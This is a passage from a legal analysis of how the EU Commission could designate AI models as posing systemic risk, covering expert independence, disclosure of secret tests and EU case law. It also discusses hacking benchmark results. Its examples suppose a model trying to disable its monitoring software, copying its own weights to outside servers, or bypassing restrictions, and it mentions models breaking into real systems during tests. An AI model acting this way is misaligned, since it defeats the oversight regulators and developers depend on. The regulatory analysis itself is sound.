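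A court would therefore probably apply something like the merger standard to the model's capabilities and a more precautionary approach to the harm that might follow. Under either approach, the evidence must be accurate and complete enough to support the Commission's conclusion.

### A rare behaviour seen only in tests

If a model tries to switch off its monitoring software in 3 of 1,000 test runs, the observed rate is 0.3 percent. With so few cases, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.9 percent. If people give the model a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 resembles the test, that is 100 such tasks a day. At the observed rate, the model would try to switch off its monitoring about once every three days.

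The figure of one in 10,000 is the weak point in this calculation. If the Commission obtained it from the provider's usage records, the risk would have some support in data. If the Commission assumed it, a provider could fairly call the whole forecast a hypothesis, even though the three test results were real.

If the model never tried to switch off the monitoring in 1,000 runs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent. The Commission could not designate the model on that basis. No number of tests can prove that a model will never do something, so the Commission would be pursuing zero risk, which the court rejected in 2002. The same would be true if the Commission predicted an escape only because a model wrote about wanting to escape, when it had never tried to.

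Relying on an artificial test would not necessarily defeat the designation. The Council relied partly on an experiment with rats, and the court did not require it to wait for an outbreak among patients. The Commission would need to explain why the model might behave the same way outside the test. It might find, for example, that training had rewarded the model for finishing tasks even when it bypassed restrictions, and that customers give it similar tasks and permissions. That explanation would serve the same purpose as the evidence about soil and roots in the insecticide case, and would be more convincing if a second team had reproduced the behaviour.

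Real incidents reduce the need for such explanations. In 2026, models broke into outside companies' real systems during tests. The Commission would not have to assume that such behaviour could cause damage outside a laboratory, although it would still have to consider how unusual the conditions were.

The Commission should also give more attention to rare behaviours when the harm would be severe. A user can often restore a file that a model has deleted, but if a model copies its own weights to an outside server, nobody may be able to recover every copy. The court gave weight to the fact that antibiotic resistance was virtually irreversible, and the Commission could make the same argument about escaped weights if it had evidence that the model could copy them.

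The Council described its antibiotic ban as an interim measure that it could reconsider after further investigation. The Commission could do something similar by stating in its decision which new results would lead it to reconsider. After six months, the provider could request reassessment based on, for example, a much larger set of tests under realistic conditions.

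## How independent must the experts be?

The experts who advise on a designation must have no ties that would give an outsider good reason to doubt their impartiality. A provider that finds such a tie does not have to prove that the tie influenced anyone. The AI Act's scientific panel excludes people who work for AI companies, but its rules barely cover shares, research funding or past jobs. A provider's lawyers would probably look for those ties first. The courts are likely to be less strict about outside evaluators, because an evaluator's ties affect how much weight a test result deserves but do not in themselves make the procedure unlawful.

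### Disagreeing with the experts

Under the Pfizer ruling, scientific advice must be excellent, transparent and independent. An authority may still reject the advice, but it must give specific reasons, and those reasons must be of at least the same scientific level as the advice.

In *Taking Reasoning Seriously*, Paskalev (2012) argues that the judges in Pfizer checked whether the institutions' conclusions followed from their stated reasons, without deciding whether the science was right. On this view, an authority's stated reasons also bind it later. Paskalev's example is a genetically modified potato, which the EU's food safety agency had supported because it was very unlikely to spread antibiotic resistance to people and because the antibiotics concerned were not important in medicine. The World Health Organization then listed those antibiotics as very important. The agency kept its conclusion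 but now said that either reason alone would have been enough, which badly damaged its credibility. In 2013 the General Court annulled the potato's authorisation because the Commission had not shown the agency's revised opinion and the attached dissents to the committees of national officials that had to vote.

The AI Act does not require the Commission to consult the panel before designating a model. But advising on which models present systemic risk is one of the panel's tasks, and in Alpharma the court said that EU institutions could act without the competent scientific committee's opinion only in exceptional circumstances. So the Commission would be unwise to skip the panel. If the panel advised against designation, the Commission would need a scientific reason to designate the model anyway, such as a new test or an error in the panel's reading of an old one, rather than just public alarm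 about an incident.

### What an opinion has to explain

The leading case on what an expert committee must write concerns amphetamine-like appetite suppressants. In 1996 the EU's medicines committee examined their link to a rare and usually fatal lung disease. It recommended keeping them on the market with changes to the product information, because patients lost 2 to 5 kilograms on average in the short term. In 1999 the committee reversed its recommendation because it now thought that an obesity drug had to work in the long term, and nobody had shown that these did. In March 2000 the Commission ordered the member states to withdraw the drugs.

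The companies sued and won in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). The Court of First Instance said that judges cannot replace a committee's assessment with their own, but can check whether the committee functioned properly and whether its opinion is consistent. The opinion must also show a "comprehensible link" between the scientific findings and the conclusions. The committee has to cite the main reports it relied on, and if it departs significantly from expert opinions the companies submitted, it has to explain why. This duty is particularly strict when the science is uncertain. An unlawful opinion makes the Commission's decision unlawful too, even though the opinion does not bind the Commission.

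The 1999 opinion was flawed because only the committee's criterion had changed since 1996. The data on effectiveness were identical, and the committee thought the risks were the same. The Commission pointed to a new medical consensus, but the guidelines it cited contained no new data, and the court found that they did not set out the criterion the committee had applied.

On appeal in 2003, the Court of Justice upheld the annulment only because the Commission lacked the power to order the withdrawals, so it did not rule on this reasoning. But the General Court has continued to use the "comprehensible link" test.

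A provider might cite Artegodan if the Commission accepted its rebuttal in spring, then designated the same model in autumn on the same test results because the panel had lowered the score it considered dangerous. The comparison is imperfect because medicines law allowed withdrawal only on a short list of grounds and the companies had already proved their products once. Still, the Commission would be much safer if it had new evidence, such as an incident or a test with better elicitation.

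### Ties to a competing product

Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights gives everyone the right to have EU bodies handle their affairs impartially. The people involved must not be biased, and the authority must also offer "sufficient guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt" about bias. Companies usually rely on this second, objective requirement. Two recent medicines cases show what it means in practice.

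Pharma Mar, a Spanish company, wanted to sell Aplidin, a drug for a bone marrow cancer. The European Medicines Agency's committee advised against it, and the Commission refused authorisation in 2018. Pharma Mar objected to two professors in the advisory group that the committee had consulted. One had chaired the group's meeting, and the other had declared work on rival products. Both had ties to a university hospital that controlled a cell therapy centre, which counted as a pharmaceutical company under the agency's rules. The General Court decided that the whole hospital therefore counted as a pharmaceutical company too, and annulled the refusal.

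The EU Court of Justice rejected that reasoning in its *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber) of 22 June 2023*. Estonia had pointed out that its only university hospital employed 4,656 people, of whom four made medicines. Berlin's Charité employed 20,900, of whom at most 100 worked in its commercial manufacturing units. Excluding everyone at such hospitals could leave the agency short of specialists, particularly for rare diseases. But people who work for or collaborate with a hospital's commercial unit still cannot advise the agency.

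Pharma Mar lost the appeal, and the Court of Justice sent the case back to the General Court. According to European Biotechnology's *EMA-Gate*, the Commission then reviewed the experts' involvement and found that one had taken part in early trials of a competing cell therapy. The Commission revoked its refusal in June 2024, and the agency had to assess the drug again, PharmTech (2024) reports.

The Court of Justice of the European Union took a stricter view in *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024). D & A Pharma had applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. After the European Medicines Agency gave a negative opinion, the company asked for a re-examination, and the agency convened a group of experts. One was a principal investigator in the European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence. A second was a consultant to the drug companies Lundbeck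 and Janssen. The agency's opinion was negative again, and the Commission refused authorisation in 2020.

The General Court saw no problem because the experts had not led the group, the group had reached its view collectively, and D & A Pharma could not point to anything biased that either expert had said. The Court of Justice disagreed on every point. Any member can have considerable influence on a confidential discussion, even if the group adopts its opinion collectively. A company also cannot prove what happened in a meeting it was not allowed to attend, so the court asks only whether the expert's position raises a legitimate doubt about impartiality.

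The General Court had also decided that the drugs did not compete, because AD 04 was for people who wanted to drink less and Hopveus for people who wanted to stop. The Court of Justice found this too narrow, since a doctor might switch the same patient from one to the other.

After setting aside the General Court's judgment, the Court of Justice annulled the refusal for a different reason. The agency had promised in published guidance to "systematically consult" a standing advisory group if the applicant asked in good time and gave reasons. D & A Pharma had asked for the psychiatry group, but the agency convened a special group because it thought that one better suited to its questions. Three members of the psychiatry group had agreed to join the special group, but this did not make the refusal lawful. If the scientific panel publishes a procedure for advising on designations, the Commission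 will have to make sure that it is followed.

### The scientific panel's rules

The European Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission says most members work in academia and the rest in public-sector bodies, independent research or civil society. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, so it is already discussing the kind of evidence that could lead to a designation.

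Article 10 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employed by any AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their two-year term. Because the ban covers every provider, it also excludes people who currently consult for a rival of the company under examination, which was the problem with Hopveus. Members must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

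An earlier draft required members to have no conflict of interest. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) explains that the final version narrowed this to independence from providers. This requirement is looser than the medicines agency's 2016 policy, as quoted in the two judgments.

| Interest | Medicines agency | AI scientific panel |
|---|---|---|
| Current job in the industry | Excluded, except as an expert witness | Excluded |
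| Current consultancy | Excluded entirely if general, otherwise from procedures on the product concerned | Excluded if it could affect independence |
| Current shares or other financial interest | Excluded, except as an expert witness | Declaration only |
| Past interests | Restrictions for up to three years, sometimes longer | No waiting period |

A panel member who meets all of these conditions could still raise a legitimate doubt. In *D & A Pharma* the agency argued that its detailed policy allowed both experts to take part, and the Court of Justice answered that the agency had to apply the policy in line with the Charter. Article 10 would also have to be applied in line with the Charter.

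Shares look like the most serious gap. A member who owned a stake in one AI company could profit if the Commission imposed costs on a competitor, and it would be hard to explain to a court why that member voted. Past employment is a smaller problem if it ended some time ago. Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, both on the panel, used to work at OpenAI, and that experience is presumably part of why they are useful. A provider would have a much stronger argument against someone who left a competitor last year and still had shares in it or a continuing agreement with it.

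Research grants fall in between. Pharma Mar suggests that a computer scientist is not compromised just because Google funds another department of the same university. It would be different if Google funded the scientist's own laboratory. The rules are also unclear about contracts held by a member's employer. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which has tested unreleased models for AI developers. Article 10 refers to the expert's contracts, not the organisation's, but a court would look at the substance of the relationship.

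Strong opinions are not a conflict of interest in this sense. Many members have warned about advanced AI, and a provider would fail if it challenged their independence on that ground. It would be harder to defend the independence of a member who had publicly demanded the designation of a particular model before seeing the evidence.

The AI Office can fill most of these gaps itself. Article 68(4) of the Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68*, requires it to "actively manage and prevent potential conflicts of interest". According to the European Ombudsman, the European Medicines Agency gives each expert's declaration of interests a risk level and checks the declarations before each scientific advice procedure starts. Members of the AI Act's scientific panel only have to update theirs when their circumstances change, so shares in a company that did not matter when declared could go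 unnoticed when that company's model later comes before the panel. The AI Office could ask for a new declaration each time a model comes up, and let the provider comment on the experts' names.

The Commission's early November list of panel members includes Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. If he helped the Office test a model and then voted to send it an alert about that model, the provider would argue that the alert was not independent. This overlap would be less serious than a commercial tie, because the Court of Justice has treated overlapping roles inside an institution more leniently than outside interests. The regulation partly addresses the problem by requiring the Commission, when it appoints a member to run an evaluation, to consider whether that affects the member's current work for the panel. Abate could also abstain from votes on models he helped test.

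### A divided or uninformed vote

A qualified alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel, or 31 of its 60 members. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving the complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or take other measures. That deadline does not apply to the designation, so the Commission cannot use it to justify a rushed designation.

A vote of 31 to 29 would be valid, but the 29 might have written down the objections the provider needs to challenge the designation, and the Commission would have to answer them in its decision. A conflict of interest is also more damaging when the vote is narrow, because without the conflicted member's vote there would be no majority and perhaps no alert. A larger majority would not remove the doubt, since under *D & A Pharma* a conflicted member may have swayed the others.

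Access to evidence could be a bigger problem than the margin. To request documents from a provider, the rapporteur, who leads the panel's work, needs authorisation from a third of the members, or 20 of 60. The AI Office can refuse the request. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and up to two contributors may see what the provider sends. The other 57 members would then vote on an alert relying partly on what three colleagues told them about the documents. A conflict of interest among those three would be very hard to excuse. Their summary would also need enough detail for the other members to form their own view.

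The panel must adopt and publish rules of procedure, which may allow votes in which members who do not reply count as agreeing. As of early November, the Commission's page about the panel linked to the members' declarations but did not mention any rules of procedure. The panel should have the rules in place before it votes on an alert, and it should not count silence as agreement in that vote. The regulation requires a decision by a majority of the members, and a provider could reasonably question whether 31 members who did not reply had made one.

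It is uncertain whether a defective alert would invalidate the designation. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, so it could argue that it would have reached the same decision anyway. That argument would be weak if the decision repeated the panel's reasoning, or if the AI Office could test the model only because of the alert. The medicines cases suggest that a court would annul the designation if the experts' opinion had a potentially decisive influence on it. If a conflict of interest came to light in time, it would be much easier to hold the vote again without the member concerned than to risk annulment.

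### Tests by providers, contractors and governments

Much of the evidence would come from people outside the Commission's procedure. The EU courts accept evidence from any source and judge its reliability by who produced it, for whom and in what circumstances. A court would therefore probably not annul a designation just because the Commission cited an interested party's test, as long as the Commission had noticed the interest and allowed for it. No court has yet applied this approach to a model evaluation.

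A provider's own tests are the easiest to use against it. A company has little reason to exaggerate how dangerous its model is, except perhaps to impress customers, and it would struggle to argue that its own tests were biased against it. It might say that it tested the model without safeguards to find the worst case, but that argument is about what the result means, not whether the tests were biased. If the provider submitted reassuring tests, the Commission could give them less weight, but under Artegodan the Commission or its experts would have to explain any significant disagreement with them.

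One company's tests of another company's model need more care. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, and both published what they found. Such results can be sound, but each company gains if the other looks dangerous, so the Commission should have someone else repeat any result that matters.

It is less clear whether evaluators who work for providers are independent enough. The AI Office is developing a system for scoring evaluators on qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an evaluator should be free from the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence". The system is meant to check whether providers of models with systemic risk meet their duties, and the AI Office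 says its views may change. Still, a provider would certainly quote these criteria if the Commission based a designation on the work of an evaluator that failed them.

A provider would struggle to object to this kind of dependence, because it usually works in the provider's favour. An evaluator that wants another contract, or early access to the next model, has a reason to be gentle, so an alarming finding from it is more believable. Evaluators do have one interest in seeing models designated, since a provider of a model with systemic risk may need outside testing and could become a customer. For an organisation with plenty of work, this is a remote benefit and a far weaker interest than the one the maker of AD 04 had in keeping Hopveus off the market.

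The AI Office can also pay contractors to run tests. Being paid by the Commission does not in itself create a conflict of interest, just as it does not for the Commission's own staff. Independent experts who carry out a formal evaluation under Article 92 must meet the same condition of independence from providers as panel members. The Act does not expressly extend that condition to contractors who test a publicly available model for the Office, but the Office should include it in their contracts and ask them about their clients as well as their shareholders.

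Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, are not always neutral, even though they have no products to sell. In August Wolff (C-680/16 P), the Court of Justice upheld a German company's complaint because the lead assessor of its drug worked for a national authority with its own interest in the case. *After a 14-year court case* (2019), by Oppenhoff, the law firm that won, reports that the Commission's restrictions on the drug fell along with the opinion they were based on. A foreign institute that only supplies a report does not have the lead assessor's role in the procedure. But if an American government body reported that a Chinese model was dangerous, as one did with DeepSeek's models in 2025, the provider would point to the rivalry between the two countries, and the Commission would want to see the logs or repeat the tests.

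### When the best experts work for the industry

Few people know how to test the most advanced models, and many of them work for a handful of companies or depend on those companies for access. The panel's rules narrow the choice further, since at least four-fifths of the members must come from the EU or its partners in the European Economic Area, while most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. Medicine has had the same difficulty for longer, and LexisNexis expects *D & A Pharma* to cause trouble for the medicines agency in rare diseases, where qualified experts are few and most of them do work for drug companies.

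In *Pharma Mar*, this shortage of experts helped persuade the Court of Justice to read the agency's exclusion narrowly. But in *D & A Pharma*, the court refused to let the agency admit people with a current interest in a rival product just to get more experts. An AI expert with a distant or indirect tie can therefore probably serve if the AI Office limits their role. Someone a competitor currently pays should not take part in the panel's deliberations, even if few others have the same knowledge.

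The panel can still learn from such people without giving them a vote. The medicines agency hears experts with financial interests as witnesses, and the panel's rules allow something similar. If at least three members ask, the chair can have the secretariat organise a hearing with outside stakeholders, and the Commission must publish the hearing's participants and conclusions. An engineer from a rival company could explain at a hearing how a model might cheat on a hacking test, and panel members without industry ties could then check the logs for cheating.

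## What must the Commission disclose, and can it rely on secret tests?

Before it designates a model, the Commission must tell the provider why, show it the evidence and consider its reply. It can probably keep some test questions secret if the provider, or experts acting for it, can still check how the test worked. It probably cannot rely on only a score from a test that nobody outside the Commission has seen. No court has ruled on a secret model evaluation, so these conclusions are inferences from rulings on other kinds of evidence, including food samples and allegations of financing terrorism.

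### The right to answer the case

Article 41 of the Charter gives everyone the right to comment before an EU body takes a decision against them, to see their file, and to receive reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty also requires the Commission to give reasons. Article 94 of the AI Act allows at least ten working days for comments. This minimum comes from an article of EU product law, *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), which makes an exception for urgent cases.

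The Commission would find it hard to show such urgency, because a designation does not take a model off the market. After a serious incident it might want the Article 55 duties to start at once, but it could usually wait two weeks.

Two weeks is a short time to respond to a complex test. The European Commission's 2026 regulation on evaluations and fines gives a provider facing a fine at least 21 days to reply, in up to 50 pages plus annexes. The regulation does not cover designations, but one of its articles refers to any time limit that the Commission sets under the AI Act. The Commission must consider the right to be heard when it sets the limit, and it can grant an extension. A provider that needs more time to rerun a test should ask for it in writing, because a refusal might help the provider in court.

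The Commission must give its reasons in the decision itself, as the Marketplace case shows. When it designates a model, it should identify the model version, describe the test and the result, compare the model with the most advanced ones, and answer the provider's main objections. It need not include the test questions, since the provider can understand without them why the Commission decided against it. Whether the provider could defend itself without seeing them is a separate issue.

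### When a breach leads to annulment

The General Court can annul a decision because the Commission gave inadequate reasons, even if the evidence would have supported the decision. If the Commission failed to hear the provider, the provider usually has to show that a hearing might have changed the outcome, for example by letting it point out a scoring error.

The courts require less of a challenger if the Commission relied on an analysis it never disclosed. *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned the Commission's January 2013 decision to prohibit the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express. The Commission expected the merger to harm competition in small parcel deliveries in 15 member states. It relied partly on an econometric model, a statistical estimate of the merger's effect on prices. UPS had seen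 earlier versions, but the Commission changed the model and did not send UPS the final version.

The General Court annulled the prohibition in March 2017. Oxera's *Return to sender* quotes the court's test, under which UPS had to show only that it would have had "even a slight chance" of defending itself better, not that the decision would have been different. The Court of Justice agreed that the prohibition should be annulled. According to EUbusiness, it also thought that judicial review would be less effective if the Commission did not disclose the methodological choices in such models.

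Model evaluations involve many choices of this kind. Suppose the AI Office shows a provider the results of a hacking test, and the provider objects that some of the tasks were in the model's training data. The Office replaces ten tasks, gives the model better tools and runs the test again. Even if the score hardly changes, the Office should send the provider the new results and method before the Commission decides.

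Lack of time would be a poor excuse for the Commission. The National Law Review quotes Advocate General Kokott as saying that if the Commission chooses to run complex economic analyses, it is responsible for finishing them in time. She was writing about mergers, where the Commission has strict deadlines. The AI Act sets no deadline for a designation.

### Which parts of a test can stay secret?

To respond to a test result, a provider needs to know what the tasks were, which tools and prompts the testers used, how many attempts they allowed and how they scored them. It also needs the logs of what its model did. If the provider had to switch off its own logging for the evaluation, the Commission's logs may be the only ones.

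But a test can lose its value once the provider has the questions. Its next model may learn the answers in training, perhaps by accident, and the Commission will not be able to tell whether a good score reflects skill or memory. Some material is also dangerous to release. A biology task might include a corrected protocol for growing a pathogen, and the log of a successful cyberattack is more or less a set of instructions.

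The danger of misuse is a weaker reason for keeping the logs from the provider itself. The provider already has the model that wrote the instructions, and presumably has security staff who could read them safely. If the Commission wants to keep unused questions out of training data, however, it should not show them to the provider. The table shows one way the Commission might handle each kind of material, though no rule prescribes this arrangement for designations.

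| Material | Main problem with disclosure | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, number of attempts and scoring method | Little | The provider |
| Logs of the provider's own model | They reveal questions and may contain dangerous instructions | The provider's outside experts, and a few of its staff where the questions are no longer secret |
| Unpublished questions and answers | Later models could learn them | The provider's outside experts |
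| Other companies' results | Business secrets | Scores for the provider, details for its outside experts |
| Pathogen details or unpatched software flaws | Misuse | Vetted experts and the court, with a summary for the provider |

The European Commission already has a similar arrangement for fines. It shows its unredacted documents to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider. They must not be the provider's employees or pass on what they see, and the Commission can require them to read the documents at its premises. They must tell the Commission if they join the provider or another company in the same market during the investigation or within three years after it ends. Such moves are quite likely among AI specialists.

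Outside experts might also want to repeat the test. If the model runs only on the provider's servers, the provider could log the questions, so the Commission would have to arrange for it to switch off logging again. With an open model, the experts can run the test on their own computers.

The rules on fines let the Commission withhold a document even from the outside experts if disclosure would do too much harm to whoever submitted it. This exception fits model testing badly, because disclosing a pathogen protocol would mainly endanger the public. Another provision excludes internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel from access to the file, but it is unlikely to protect a test written by the AI Office if the Commission uses the result against a provider. In the UPS case, the Commission had to disclose an econometric model even though the model was its own work.

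The Commission could also give the provider a random sample of the test questions and stop using those questions. If it disclosed 20 of 100 questions and three were faulty, the provider could reasonably estimate that about 15 of the 100 were faulty. The Commission would then have to check the other 80 or explain why the result still held.

### The right to contest a test result

In *Steffensen*, which the Court of Justice of the European Communities decided in 2003, German inspectors had sampled a company's sausages from shops on six days between May 1997 and March 1999. Laboratories found their quality too low for the "country-style" label, and the local authority fined Joachim Steffensen, the company's product supervisor, 500 Deutschmarks. Each time, the inspectors had left a second sample in the shop so that the manufacturer could get another opinion. None of these samples reached the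 company, and shops generally kept them for only a month.

The court held that EU food law gave the manufacturer a right to a second opinion, which it could not use effectively without knowing about the samples. But the court did not automatically exclude the laboratory results. The German judge had to consider whether they concerned a technical field that judges do not know, whether they were likely to dominate the assessment of the facts, and whether Steffensen still had a real opportunity to comment on them. If using the results would make the hearing unfair, the judge had to exclude them.

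The court took this test from *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. That court is not an EU institution, but the EU courts follow its case law on fair hearings. The Mantovanellis' daughter had died of hepatitis after treatment for an infected thumb. They blamed halothane, an anaesthetic the hospital had given her eleven times. A French court appointed an expert, who interviewed five hospital staff without telling the parents. He concluded that doctors had used the drug properly, and the parents lost.

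The Strasbourg judges held, by five votes to four, that being able to criticise the report in court after receiving it did not give the parents a real opportunity to comment effectively. The expert had answered the same question that the French court had to decide, in a field its judges did not understand, and the French courts had refused to order another report. Three of the dissenting judges replied that the parents had had more than three years to challenge the findings and could have hired a medical expert. Their objection is reasonable, and the narrow vote suggests that a provider with its own evaluation team would have a harder case than the parents did.

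*Mantovanelli* still gives the AI Office good reason to invite the provider's comments before it or its experts finish their report. But the case concerned a court-appointed expert, and the Strasbourg court said that parties have no general right to attend an expert's interviews. The judgment therefore gives little support for a right to watch the AI Office test a model.

The AI Act also does not give providers a right to a second opinion. In food law, the article *Second expert opinion* still lets a business pay another qualified expert to review the documents behind a test. An AI provider would have to argue that its general right to a fair hearing includes something similar.

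The provider is better off than Steffensen in one respect, because it usually still has the model. If the Commission describes its method well, the provider can build a similar test and run it. But if the AI Office trained the model further, perhaps to remove its safeguards, and then deleted that version, the provider could not retest it, just as Steffensen could not retest the lost sausages. The Office should keep any such version until the case is over, and should ask the provider to keep the original.

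The Commission's best precedent for relying on a test that nobody can fully check is *Unitrading Ltd v Staatssecretaris van Financiën*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 2014. Unitrading had imported garlic into the Netherlands and declared it as Pakistani. An American laboratory concluded that the garlic came from China, which meant a higher duty, but refused to disclose further details of its examination. The Court of Justice held that the Dutch courts could still use the result, even if it was decisive. Unitrading knew the reasons for the decision, had seen everything the judges had seen, and could submit other evidence. The Dutch judges were free to decide how much weight to give the result, and had to use their own powers of inquiry if Unitrading could not otherwise rebut it.

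A provider could distinguish *Unitrading* if the AI Office had run the test itself, because the Dutch customs authority knew no more about the laboratory's methods than Unitrading did, whereas the AI Office would be withholding information it had. *Unitrading* is more relevant when an outside evaluator refuses to share its questions even with the Commission. But the Commission has its own duty of care and would struggle to show that it had carefully examined a test it could not see, so it should treat such a result as supporting evidence.

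### Evidence withheld for security

The leading EU case on secret evidence is *Kadi II* (C-584/10 P, 2013, available on BAILII). The EU had frozen the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, because a United Nations committee had listed him as an associate of Osama bin Laden. The Court of Justice annulled the first freeze because nobody had told him the reasons for it. The committee then released a short summary of its reasons (*Kadi II, or the happy ending of K's trial*, Diritti Comparati), and the Commission kept him on the EU's list.

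In Kadi's second case, the Court of Justice explained how judges should deal with secret evidence. The authority must prove its reasons, but it need not produce everything it has. It cannot withhold evidence from the court on grounds of secrecy. The judges decide whether security prevents disclosure to the person concerned. If security does not prevent it and the authority still refuses, they ignore the evidence. If it does, they may accept a compromise such as a summary, but they must consider whether the evidence deserves less weight because the person could not answer it.

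The Commission lost because it had only the committee's summary. The summary alleged that Kadi had owned companies in Albania that passed money to extremists, but it did not identify the companies or the extremists or give any dates. The other allegations were specific enough, but the Commission had no evidence to support them.

A designation stating that "confidential tests have revealed serious biological capabilities" would be about as vague as the allegation about Albania. Without publishing a protocol, the Commission could instead say that the model solved 12 of 15 laboratory problems, describe the skills they required and give the scores of other leading models. The Commission would still have to let the judges see the evidence. If a foreign government had supplied only the score and would not release the logs, the court would probably disregard the score.

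The Court of Justice also held that a listing can stand on one proven reason if that reason is sufficient in itself, because listings are preventive measures. The same rule could apply to a designation. But the Commission has to assess the Annex XIII criteria together, so a court may find it hard to tell whether the open evidence would have been enough without the secret test. If the Commission would have designated the model on the open evidence alone, it should say so in the decision.

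### Confidential material in court

The General Court's rules of procedure (2015) have separate provisions for ordinary confidential material and for material that concerns security. Article 103 covers confidential documents that the court has ordered a party to produce. The judges weigh confidentiality against the other side's need to see the documents. They can disclose the documents subject to undertakings, or have the party that produced them supply a summary or a version without the sensitive parts.

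Article 105 covers material relating to the security of the EU or its member states, or to their international relations. The judges can base their ruling on such material without showing it to the other side if this is strictly necessary, but they must take into account that the other side could not comment on it. The court also has special security rules for handling such material.

Details that would help someone make a pathogen could well come under Article 105. Test questions that the AI Office keeps secret only so it can reuse them probably could not, because disclosing them would be inconvenient but would seldom threaten security. The Commission would have to let the provider's representatives see those questions in some form. Lawyers alone may not notice a faulty hacking task, so the provider should ask the court to let a technical expert see the questions on the same terms.

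The Commission should show the provider the evidence before it makes the decision, when the provider's comments could still change the result. Disclosure in court does not repair a failure to do so.

### Can the judges appoint their own expert?

The General Court can commission an expert report, but it rarely does. Delcroix (2019), in *La fiabilité et l'autorité des avis scientifiques*, a master's thesis on scientific advice in EU case law, explains that the judges are reluctant to use this power and rely on the parties' experts instead. A reply to a 2019 questionnaire from EUFJE, the environmental judges' association, states that scientific evidence is of "very limited relevance" to the EU courts' practice, because the institutions have wide discretion and make the scientific findings themselves. That is an overstatement, given how closely the judges examined the titanium dioxide study,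 but the institutions' role helps explain why the judges seldom commission their own expert.

The wood pulp cartel case is a well-known exception. The Court of Justice asked experts whether producers must have colluded to charge such similar prices. The experts found that the way the market worked was a more plausible explanation, and in 1993 the court annulled much of the Commission's decision.

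A provider should therefore pay for its own experts rather than count on the court to appoint one. It might have more success asking the court for a neutral expert on a narrow factual question, such as whether the model had access to the answers to a secret test. An expert could check that under a duty of confidentiality without deciding whether the model was dangerous, so the judges would not take over the Commission's assessment.

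### When the model changes before the judgment

The judges assess a designation on the facts at the date of the decision, and may take years. UPS waited six years from the prohibition to the final judgment. By then FedEx had bought TNT, and UPS could only seek compensation, which the General Court later refused. An AI provider might replace its model several times in that period.

Some later tests can still be relevant. If the provider has kept the designated version, a test in 2029 can show what that version could do in 2027. A rerun that exposed a bug in the Commission's original scoring would probably count, because the bug already existed when the Commission made its decision and the Commission could have found it. A better test that researchers invented only after the decision would be much less useful. The ByteDance ruling suggests that the provider may also have trouble relying on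 a test it could have run during the procedure but chose not to.

As in the Marketplace case, the Commission must take account of an update released before its decision, even if the provider has already submitted its comments. An update released after the decision does not necessarily end the provider's duties, because the Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's life. The provider can request reassessment while its court case continues. If the Commission then maintains the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52 Procedure*.

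Withdrawing the model need not end the case either, as revoking Stripchat's designation did not. The EU had removed Kadi from its sanctions list when the Court of Justice ruled, but the court held that annulment could still restore his reputation. A provider could make the same argument about its place on the public list of models with systemic risk. The provider would have a stronger interest in a ruling if the Commission were seeking to fine it for breaches of its Article 55 duties that occurred before the withdrawal, because annulment would remove the designation on which those duties depended.

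## How strong is the evidence of dangerous capabilities?

There is good evidence that some models can break into poorly defended computer networks in tests, but much weaker evidence that a model can help a beginner make a biological weapon. Tests of both dangers have known flaws, and the Commission could answer most of them in its decision. The hardest to answer is that a test is usually easier than carrying out the real attack.

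### From a threat to a score

A capability test starts with a threat, such as criminals breaking into a company's network. Testers can't let a model attack a real company, so they choose tasks that represent the threat. They try to elicit the model's best performance by giving it tools, clear instructions and enough time. Then they score its performance and compare the score with those of people or other models. Finally, someone has to infer from the score how much harm the model could do outside the test.

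Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests how well AI models can attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". The network has about 20 machines, and a complete attack requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model starts with access to one part of the network. Testers count how many steps it completes before using 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

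This kind of test can go wrong at every stage. The simulated network may be easier to attack than a real one, the model may find a shortcut, or it may run out of tokens just before it would have succeeded. The 20-hour figure is an estimate, so the comparison with a human expert is also uncertain.

Even scoring requires judgment, because when a model refuses a dangerous task, testers don't know whether it could have done it. Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This makes OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous skill, but may credit the model with skills it lacks. If the Commission scored another company's model this way, it should also report the score without the refusals.

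### A hacking test by two governments

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published a joint evaluation of Kimi K3. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had just launched the model and was about to release its weights publicly. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It completed the whole attack in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 for the best models.

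The institutes also used ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. Models are given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and must write code that exploits them. The most capable models gained the ability to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

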